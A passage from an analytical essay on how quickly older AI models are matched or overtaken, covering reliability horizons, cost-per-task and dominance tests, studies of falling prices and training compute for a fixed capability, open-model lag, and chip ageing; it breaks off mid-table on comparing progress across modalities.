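The October test covered only leading models, so it does not measure a two-year gap, but it does show where such a gap becomes useful to an employer. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. On this task, the newer model saves time compared with an older one if a person still has to correct most of the older model's charts. On the other tasks, a newer model may only give the employee a better draft to correct.

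### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of office work. Models complete assignments from many professions, and experienced professionals in each field compare the results with a human expert's work without knowing which is which. The assignments come with a clear brief, so they resemble freelance commissions more than an ordinary day on the job.

OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. Gains of that size between successive models suggest that AI systems are still improving quickly at professional work. But only OpenAI can run the test, and adding up these gains would be a poor way to estimate the total improvement since 2024.

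### Whether consistency has kept up

An average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. A system that fails on the same tasks is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. One way to measure consistency is to repeat every task and count only those the system gets right every time.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. A company that looked only at the average might be disappointed by how often the same request produced a different answer.

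It is harder to establish whether consistency has improved as fast as average success. METR finds similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, which would suggest that it has, but both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR notes that better results on long tasks can even lower a system's 80% horizon by making the fitted curve flatter.

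Results on OpenAI's research tasks suggest slower progress. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports this. If the tasks lie in the middle of each range, and METR's type of curve is drawn through the two rates for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

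The 80% figures are well below the data's two-hour minimum, so they could easily be wrong. Still, together with Naam's finding, they suggest that reliability on real work is more likely than not improving more slowly than average success. High reliability is also hard to measure. METR's note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Some jobs, especially those in which mistakes are costly and hard to spot, need at least 98% reliability before automation is worthwhile.

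### Short and routine jobs

The gap between old and new systems shrinks as the job gets shorter. On METR's curve with β set to 1, a system with a 35-minute horizon has a 13% chance of completing a four-hour task, and one with a 12-hour horizon has a 75% chance. On a one-minute task, the chances are 97% and 99.9%. The curve is least reliable at such extremes, but the general pattern matches the results in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where models from early 2025 succeeded on almost all of the shortest tasks.

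According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic suggests its small Haiku 5.5 model for the simplest high-volume jobs, such as sorting documents or extracting details from them. This suggests that these jobs need little of what the newest flagship models add, but it does not prove that a 2024 system would do them equally well, because Haiku 5.5 is a current model.

Suppose a museum uses o1 to sort 500 visitor comments a month by topic, and o1 gets 97% of them right. A staff member checks the results and corrects the 15 mistakes, spending half a minute on each. A perfect system would save her seven and a half minutes a month. The museum has little reason to replace o1 unless the newer system is cheaper or would let her stop checking.

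## What it now costs to buy the old system's performance

An old system that still does its job well may be obsolete because of its price. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in May 2024. Less than nine months later, Google offered a model for $0.18 that did at least as well on three widely used measures. The general rate at which AI is getting cheaper is much harder to pin down. Published estimates of how far prices fall in a single year range from 7% to 900-fold.

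### How to test for dominance

An old system is dominated if a model now on sale scores at least as high on every test that best represents the buyer's work and costs no more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for a single benchmark, but also requires the other model to be strictly better on either score or cost, so two identical models do not dominate each other.

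The relevant cost is that of a finished task:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Both prices are per million tokens. Developers charge for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output tokens. A new model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a user can spot a failure and try again, the average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per success, while one that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 3.3 cents. If a person has to check every answer, their time will often cost more than the tokens.

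Even a new model can be worse value than its alternatives. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that, for every effort setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol either scored higher on its composite index at no extra cost or matched Terra's score for less.

### GPT-4o was matched within nine months

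Epoch AI's 2025 price data are enough to run the test on GPT-4o. They give a single price per million tokens that combines input and output. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam with doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $7.50 | $0.18 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53% | 62% |
| MMLU | 87% | 88% |
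| Arena rating | 1,285 | 1,358 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on all three measures and cost about 1/42 as much. The MMLU result is best treated as a tie, because OpenAI's table gives GPT-4o 88.0%. This evidence suggests that a much cheaper model matched or beat GPT-4o before it was nine months old, at least on exam questions and everyday chat. None of the three measures tests long programming jobs, so a programmer would have needed further evidence.

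The cheapest match depends on how many tests the buyer cares about. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 equalled GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beat it on two sets of mathematics problems for $0.12. But Phi 4 does not appear among the models that reached 86% on MMLU, so a buyer who also wanted that score had to wait for Gemini 2.0 Flash and pay $0.18.

The price ratio also depends on which date's price is used for the old system. Using the $4.38 that OpenAI charged for the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o reduces the ratio from 42 to 24. The August version's Arena rating was 1,337, higher than the original's but still below Gemini's.

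By 2026, similar performance cost far less. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of answering test questions, including all the tokens a model uses. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Luna could reach 81.25% on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 a question, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. At GPT-4o's later price, $0.0004 would have bought about 90 tokens, too few for a GPQA question and a worked answer. Luna does much better than GPT-4o on this exam and costs less.

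The closest comparison for o1 is o3, the reasoning model that succeeded it in early 2025. Emberson and Roodman put the cost of reaching 81.25% with o3 at $0.30 a question, 725 times what it later cost with Luna. Since o1 was weaker than o3, matching it on this exam should cost no more than matching o3. o1 is very likely dominated on science questions with a definite answer, but we can't conclude from one exam that it is dominated on other tasks.

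Buyers can also match some old systems without paying for tokens. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scores about the same as o1 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Someone who already owns such a card has to set the model up but pays only for electricity.

### One market, three price changes

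Economists have several ways to measure price changes when products improve, and each gives a different result even for the same market. Suppose the only model on sale is A, which costs $10. A year later A still costs $10, but buyers can also get B, which is better and costs $10, or C, which is as good as A and costs $1.

An economist who tracks each model's own price finds no change, because A still costs $10. One who tracks the lowest price for A's performance finds a 90% fall, from $10 to $1. A third might fit a line relating price to capability and use the typical price at A's level. That price is about $3.16, the geometric mean of A's and C's prices, which gives a fall of 68%.

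All three are correct. The first applies to a customer who never switches, the second to one who always switches to the best deal, and the third to the market's price list as a whole.

### What the studies found

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which a buyer could match well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores tracked, prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

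PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a widely quoted figure from a Stanford report, based on the same kind of comparison. The price of GPT-3.5's performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07. Those prices match Epoch AI's entries for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on MMLU.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, so their figures include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They fitted the equation

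log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and β₂ shows how fast the cost changes for a fixed score. Their main estimates leave out models that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold on a mock version of the AIME. They summarise the overall pace as 5- to 10-fold.

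Emberson and Roodman estimated how fast the cost of a given level of performance fell on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, using data from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI summarised their result in September 2026 as a 13-fold fall each year. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter on the mathematics benchmarks, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games, or 7- to 9-fold a year.

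Zhu tracked posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that models already on sale hardly became cheaper. Their prices fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms).

**Price regressed on capability.** Zhu also fitted

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and δ measures how the price of a fixed capability changes from month to month. This quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or 40%. The average posted price rose slightly over the same period, so the whole fall came from developers selling better models at similar prices.

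The OECD's quality-adjusted price index covers other kinds of AI as well as text. Zhu reports that it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, a log rate of 0.88 a year.

The last column of the table assumes that each rate stays constant for two years.

| Study and measure | Change per year | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, each model's own price | 7% lower | 13% lower |
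| Zhu, price regressed on capability | 40% lower | 64% lower (20% to 83%) |
| OECD index | 59% lower | 83% lower |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost per benchmark run | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 25 to 100 times cheaper |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost per question | 13 times cheaper | about 170 times cheaper |
| Epoch AI (2025), price per token | 9 to 900 times cheaper | 81 to 810,000 times cheaper |

The highest figure is not a believable two-year forecast. Epoch AI notes that the fastest price drops it found all occurred in the most recent year of data and may not last. A single cheap release can also produce an enormous yearly rate. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems 66 days after GPT-4o came out, for $0.26 instead of $7.50. If the price had kept falling at that rate for a year, the same performance would have become over 100 million times cheaper.

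Emberson and Roodman's most striking example, a 725-fold fall in cost from o3 to Luna in less than 18 months, is also much steeper than their typical result. At 13-fold a year, the fall over 18 months would be only about 47-fold.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from whether one follows the cheapest deal or the whole market, as with models A, B and C. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price in his own data, and it still fell by far less than 5-fold a year. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year (0.46 in logs). Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold.

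The level of performance seems to matter more. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, which is close to Zhu's 1.6. GPT-4o's history may explain why ordinary performance was no longer getting cheaper so fast. Phi 4 offered GPT-4o's GPQA score for $0.12 by January 2025, when Zhu's main period begins, so most of the fall had already happened.

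Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The slowdown is clear on three of the five benchmarks. A possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

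This slowdown affects how quickly the cost of matching a system like o1, which led the field when it came out, should fall. If the quarterly fall shrinks steadily from 66% to 32%, that cost drops by a factor of roughly 250 to 350 over the first two years, compared with 170 at a constant 13-fold annual rate, and by a factor of less than 5 in the third year. For a model that was already ordinary in late 2024, the slowdown would be further along at the start, so the cost of matching it would fall less over two years.

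The estimated fall in price also depends on which models are included and how much each counts. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model instead of only the best deals, the annual fall shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on the mock AIME. For 56 models with records of actual use in 2025, Zhu's regression gives a fall of about 7-fold a year, within the range Gundlach and colleagues report, but over 20-fold if the most-used models count for more. Popular models evidently got cheaper for their quality much faster than the average listed model.

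All of these estimates have wide margins of error. The 90% interval for Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA result runs from a 2.4-fold to an 11.5-fold fall in price a year. Their interval for SWE-bench Verified is wider, from a 32-fold fall to an increase of almost 50%, because they had only 13 data points. Zhu's central figure ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on how he treats errors in measured capability and which benchmarks link the old models to the new.

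### A fall that comes in steps

Prices for a fixed capability fall unevenly. Half of the total change in Zhu's index occurred in two months, February and September 2025. The February drop came mostly from the release of DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a few other models, and the September drop from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month.

After that, the fall seems to have paused. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 in logs, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so it may have fallen or risen a little. Projecting a 40% annual fall from these data would be unwise. Developers may have started cutting prices again since then. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Latent Space describes large price cuts for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models, but these cuts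 probably came too late to affect Zhu's figures.

Zhu's paper gives different rates of decline in different versions. The first version reported a fall of 0.73 a year up to August 2026. Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies, and later concluded that the sharp August drop reflected this change of source. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The November 2026 version uses prices only up to July and reports a fall of 0.51 a year.

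That version also withdraws the earlier result on the price per completed task. Zhu now has three estimates of how that price changed. One shows a fall and two show a rise, but all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

This does not contradict the 13-fold fall that Emberson and Roodman found. Zhu could not test their result because his data on tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that at some point offered the cheapest performance in their study. Their finding and that of Gundlach and colleagues are good evidence that the cost of answering benchmark questions has fallen steeply. They are weaker evidence about paid work because, as Emberson and Roodman warn, developers may train models specifically for well-known tests.

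### Why bills can rise while prices fall

Many people's experience seems to contradict this. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* notes that the credits in paid AI plans seem to run out faster with each new generation of leading models. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the speaker said companies are spending more on AI, although it has never been cheaper, because they use more premium products such as coding agents.

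Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Both can happen at once because the performance people buy keeps changing. In their example, the price of computing a given answer falls 10-fold, but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computing, so the best performance costs 10 times as much.

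GPT-6.2 Astra's list price averages $16 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. That is about 3.7 times what GPT-4o cost at the end of 2024, and a buyer who switches will pay even more per task if Astra writes more than GPT-4o did. But Claude Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

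Cheaper models also follow soon after the expensive ones. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Claude Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, at about a third of the cost per task. Luna scored 8 points lower than Sol and cost about 80% less. Its score of 51 equals what GPT-5.4, a former OpenAI flagship, scored at a high effort setting.

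Rising bills also mean that someone with a fixed budget has gained less in two years than the rise in the best scores would imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the log odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year among the best-value models, but by only 0.68 a year at constant cost. Over two years, those rates would multiply the odds by about 13 and 4, respectively. The difference was much smaller on the mock AIME, where holding cost constant reduced the pace by about 15%.

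The newest models could still be good value at a higher price if they replace expensive human work. An analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of using AI systems and people for the same tasks. The length of task that the systems could complete kept doubling about every three months, even when the analyst counted only those whose cost stayed within a strict limit relative to human labour.

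This is consistent with rising bills, because a longer job costs more whether a person or an AI does it. If a job is ten times as long, the bill can grow tenfold and remain the same fraction of a worker's pay. The Redwood analysis has an important weakness, which its author acknowledges. AI systems may mostly succeed on the tasks that are cheapest for them at any given length, so the costs it records may be lower than those of a typical workload.

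A buyer who only wants o1's performance therefore doesn't have to pay the newest models' high prices. Those prices don't by themselves show that progress since 2024 came only from spending more.

### When a cheap match is a reason to switch

A customer who keeps an old model gets almost none of these savings, because developers rarely cut its price much. If Zhu's rate held for two years, the old model would become only 13% cheaper. Pplware notes that real users do not constantly switch to the cheapest model, although Emberson and Roodman's method assumes they do.

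Switching has costs of its own. Someone has to rewrite prompts, test the new model on the firm's own work and perhaps change software. The time it takes to recover them is

payback in months = switching cost / (tasks per month × saving per task)

Suppose that in February 2025 a garden centre used GPT-4o to write plant labels, at 2 million tokens a month. GPT-4o cost it $8.76 a month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have cost $0.36 if it used the same number of tokens. If switching took $300 of staff time, the garden centre would need three years to recover that money. An online marketplace that used 2 billion tokens a month would have saved $8,400 a month, and would have recovered even a $20,000 switching cost in less than three months.

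The same model dominated GPT-4o for both businesses, at the same price ratio. GPT-4o was obsolete for the marketplace, which had a strong reason to replace it, but the garden centre could reasonably have kept it until OpenAI withdrew it or the staff had to revise the labels anyway. A lower price per token matters even less to a subscriber who pays one monthly fee for several models, since it does not change the bill.

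A low matching price is most convincing when the cheaper model has also passed a test on the buyer's own tasks. Equal benchmark scores do not guarantee that it will pass, but when the price difference is large, the buyer can choose a more expensive model to be safer about quality and still save money. The marketplace could have chosen a model five times as expensive as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still have cut its bill by almost 80%.

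A buyer who only needs the old level of performance gets most of the savings from the first switch. Moving from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.0 Flash saved $4.20 per million tokens, and even a free successor could save only another 18 cents. Such a buyer has little to gain from waiting or switching again, although Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt a service now, or stay loyal to its supplier, if something better and cheaper will appear within weeks or months.

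## How much compute it takes to match the old system

An old system's performance gets cheaper partly because developers learn to reach it with less training compute. In July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI released o1, Alibaba released an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, that scored 3 points higher than o1 on Epoch AI's capability index. Training it took an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4 two years earlier.

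### Spending more and needing less

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability is a measure of efficiency, and it has been falling. People often confuse it with the compute that developers use for their newest models, an input that has been rising. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth in this input of 4.1 times a year for notable models, or about 17 times over two years.

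A rise in training compute does not prove that models got better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 137.7 on Epoch AI's index. A month later, DeepSeek released a version of its V3 model that scored within a point of GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. GPT-5 followed that August with a score of 150, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had chosen a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

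Company spending is an even less direct measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Such totals cover much more than training finished models. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI.

### Deriving the saving

Ho and colleagues describe the relationship between compute and capability as

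C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability on the fitted scale, F is its training compute, and log is the natural logarithm. The number b represents the quality of the method, including both training data and algorithms. The number k measures how much capability rises with compute. When k is at its average value of 0.168, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability, or 3 points on Epoch AI's index (the ECI).

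Solving for F gives the compute needed to reach a given capability:

F = e^((C − b)/k)

If b rises by Δb and C stays the same, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. With k = 0.168, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in one year and about 34 in two.

A rough check supports these numbers. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for 0.30 of that. To account for the other 0.25, compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.25/0.168), or about 4.5, each year. This is close to the 4.1 that Gundlach and colleagues cite. So better methods and more compute each explain about half of the improvement. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a similar estimate of 55% for better methods, although it draws partly on Epoch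 AI's own estimates.

### Why the answer runs from 1 to 50

The factor of 6 depends heavily on k. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They found three suitable families, all from Meta, with four models each.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Less compute each year (95% interval) | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
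| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) | 25 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) | 16 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) | 400 times |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress, which raises Δb. The formula then divides this larger Δb by a smaller k. Across the intervals, the possible fall in the compute needed ranges from none to 50-fold in a year. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

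The estimated saving also depends on other choices in the analysis. Estimating k from all models with known compute raised it to 0.22 and lowered the yearly saving to 2.7 times. This approach probably overstates the effect of compute, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Looking instead for the least compute that reached each narrow band of capability gave savings of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

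### Three times a year or sixty

An older estimate, from a 2024 paper that Ho also led, is about 3 times a year. It covers only the initial training, or pre-training, of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this estimate is close to a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the estimate of 3 in Gundlach and colleagues' study of prices. But that study measured savings in running models, so it only indirectly supports an estimate about training them.

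At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the training run that used the least compute to reach each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its median estimate is that the compute needed falls about 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, was measuring "catch-up", in which developers reproduce a capability that somebody has already achieved. This can be easier than leading because developers can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. They usually count only the smaller model's compute and leave out the compute used to build the stronger one.

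One reader reasonably objected that inefficient models, namely Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points. A week after xAI announced Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores about 3 ECI points higher and took roughly a tenth of the compute. AI methods can't have become ten times as efficient in a week, so most of that difference comes from Grok 3's inefficiency.

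However, removing both models left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average only to 44. The reader accepted that these two models were not the main cause but still thought the method unreliable, because its results for single capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year.

The choice of starting model can distort an individual comparison. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, took 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B, released less than eight months earlier, scored slightly lower and took 17 times as much compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of more than 80 per year. GPT-4, released two years before Gemma, took 9 times as much compute as Gemma, which implies a factor of only 3 per year.

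Gemma also scores 5 ECI points higher than GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 would have taken less compute than Gemma used. Adjusting for this with k = 0.168 raises the two-year saving from 9 times to about 33 times. This matches the formula's prediction almost exactly, but partly by luck, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to match an older system falls by a factor of 10 each year, including gains from post-training. His 80% interval runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 50.

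| Estimate | Less compute each year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, pre-training only | 3 times | 9 times |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 34 times |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times (2–50) | 100 times (4–2,500) |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16 to 60 times | about 260 to 3,600 times |

The catch-up definition best fits the question of matching an old system, since a developer in 2026 can learn from that system's successors. But its estimates are the least stable, so a factor of 10 a year seems a more sensible central figure than 60. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the reduction in compute for o1 itself, because the company has not published how much its training took.

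### Savings that grow with size

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold saving, although multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains that developers announce separately would therefore probably exaggerate progress.

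Unlike the others, one change saved more compute as training runs grew. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how far this could go with a method that saves 2-fold in a tiny training run and 1,000-fold in an enormous one.

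Gundlach and colleagues then projected their results to the size of leading models in 2023. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this projection is right, part of the measured progress in methods came from developers using known methods in bigger training runs. Developers with little compute would have gained much less.

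Epoch AI notes that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, while the projection goes up to 10²³, 100,000 times as many. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test better data. Both of the big changes were known by 2022, so they can explain the difference between 2024 and 2026 models only through larger training runs. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little.

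### Smaller models that match old flagships

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but they usually publish the size of models that people can download. The size of the smallest model that matches an old flagship is therefore an easier indicator to check. Gemma 3 27B has a fifteenth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and scores 2 points higher. Better methods can also improve a model without making it larger. Gemma 3 27B scores 9 points higher than Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size, came out less than nine months earlier and took almost as much compute to train.

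The smallest model to match OpenAI's o1 so far may be Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026. It has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. OpenAI has not published o1's size. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 2 points higher than o1 in Epoch AI's table, but the margins of error overlap, so the result is best treated as a tie.

### How long open models take to catch up

Another practical measure is the delay before anyone can download a model as good as the old one. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an earlier measurement, the gap was three months, or 7 points.

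*How far behind are open models* (2026) recorded when closed and open models first passed the same scores on 17 benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. By 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The delay had been shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

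Open models trail closed ones by longer on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that developers of open models train more heavily for public benchmarks or fail to keep the test questions out of their training data. The delay measured on private tests may be too long, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores. OpenAI's access to some FrontierMath problems could also have made closed models seem further ahead. Even so, the delay on ordinary work is probably longer than the delay on public benchmarks.

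By any of these estimates, an open model should match a closed flagship from late 2024 well before the flagship is two years old. Open models have also become more useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay closed-model companies for.

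A model that matches the old system takes longer to reach home computers, because it has to fit on one graphics card. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated this delay at 6 to 12 months for an NVIDIA RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer because small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that the same card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index and was released 3.4 months after it. If Osman is right, GPT-5.4's level would reach a home computer almost two years after its release, a much longer delay than Epoch AI measured. Osman's figure is a practitioner's forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that every flagship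 will fit on a desktop within a year.

### Why chips age more slowly

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of the fall in the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025. Better methods cut the cost about 3-fold a year, significantly more than cheaper hardware did. A two-year-old chip has therefore probably fallen less far behind new chips than a two-year-old model has fallen behind new models.

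Some statistics make chips look shorter-lived than they are. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the computing power of all installed NVIDIA chips doubles every 10 months, and that new flagship chips provide most of it within three years of their release. The three-year figure doesn't measure how long chips last, because at that rate the total grows 12-fold in three years, and older chips would provide only about 8% of it even if nobody ever switched one off.

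The same calculation for two years gives 19%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a more recent Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, which would reduce the share to 9%. These shares are small because capacity is growing rapidly, and they are not evidence that owners are scrapping two-year-old chips.

Owners currently have good reason to keep older chips. According to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In November, Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Shortages can keep a chip in use even when a new one would do the same work for less. If supply catches up, owners may retire the chips that use the most electricity for each answer, and two-year-old chips could then lose value much faster.

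A chip can also become more useful as models improve. Someone who bought a graphics card in 2024 to run Gemma 2 27B could probably have switched in March 2025 to Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size. Gemma 3 27B scores 9 ECI points higher, so the owner would have gotten better answers from the same card.

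## Which measures can be compared across modalities

Progress in different modalities (the kinds of input or output a system handles, such as text, video or speech) is measured in different units, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone which modality has moved furthest in two years. A coding model that gains ten points on a benchmark completes ten more tasks in every hundred. A video generator that gains ten rating points is expected to win 51.4% of votes against its predecessor. A speech recogniser whose word error rate falls by one point makes one fewer mistake per hundred words spoken, counting wrong, missing and added words.

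Putting every score between 0 and 1 does not make scores comparable across modalities. The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a database of AI prices and quality, defines a speech recogniser's quality as 1 minus its word error rate, and an image generator's as its arena rating rescaled to the same range. A recogniser with a quality of 0.94 makes 6 mistakes per hundred words. An image generator at 0.94 is near the top of a ranking, but the score doesn't measure how many of its pictures are usable. If the best and worst generators set the ends of the range, a new leader would also lower the other generators' scores, even though their pictures had not changed. The scores are useful within each modality, which is how the OECD presents them, but averaging them across modalities would be meaningless.

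### Five translations

Some measures can be compared across modalities because they express a gain as a share, a ratio or a number of months.

| Translation | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of new over old | (wins + half the ties) / all votes | Blind votes on the same requests |
| Share of remaining error removed | (old error − new error) / (old error − lowest achievable error) | Both systems' errors on one test, and an estimate of the lowest achievable error |
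| Months until matched | release date of the first cheaper or open system that is as good − release date of the old system | Dated scores for many systems |
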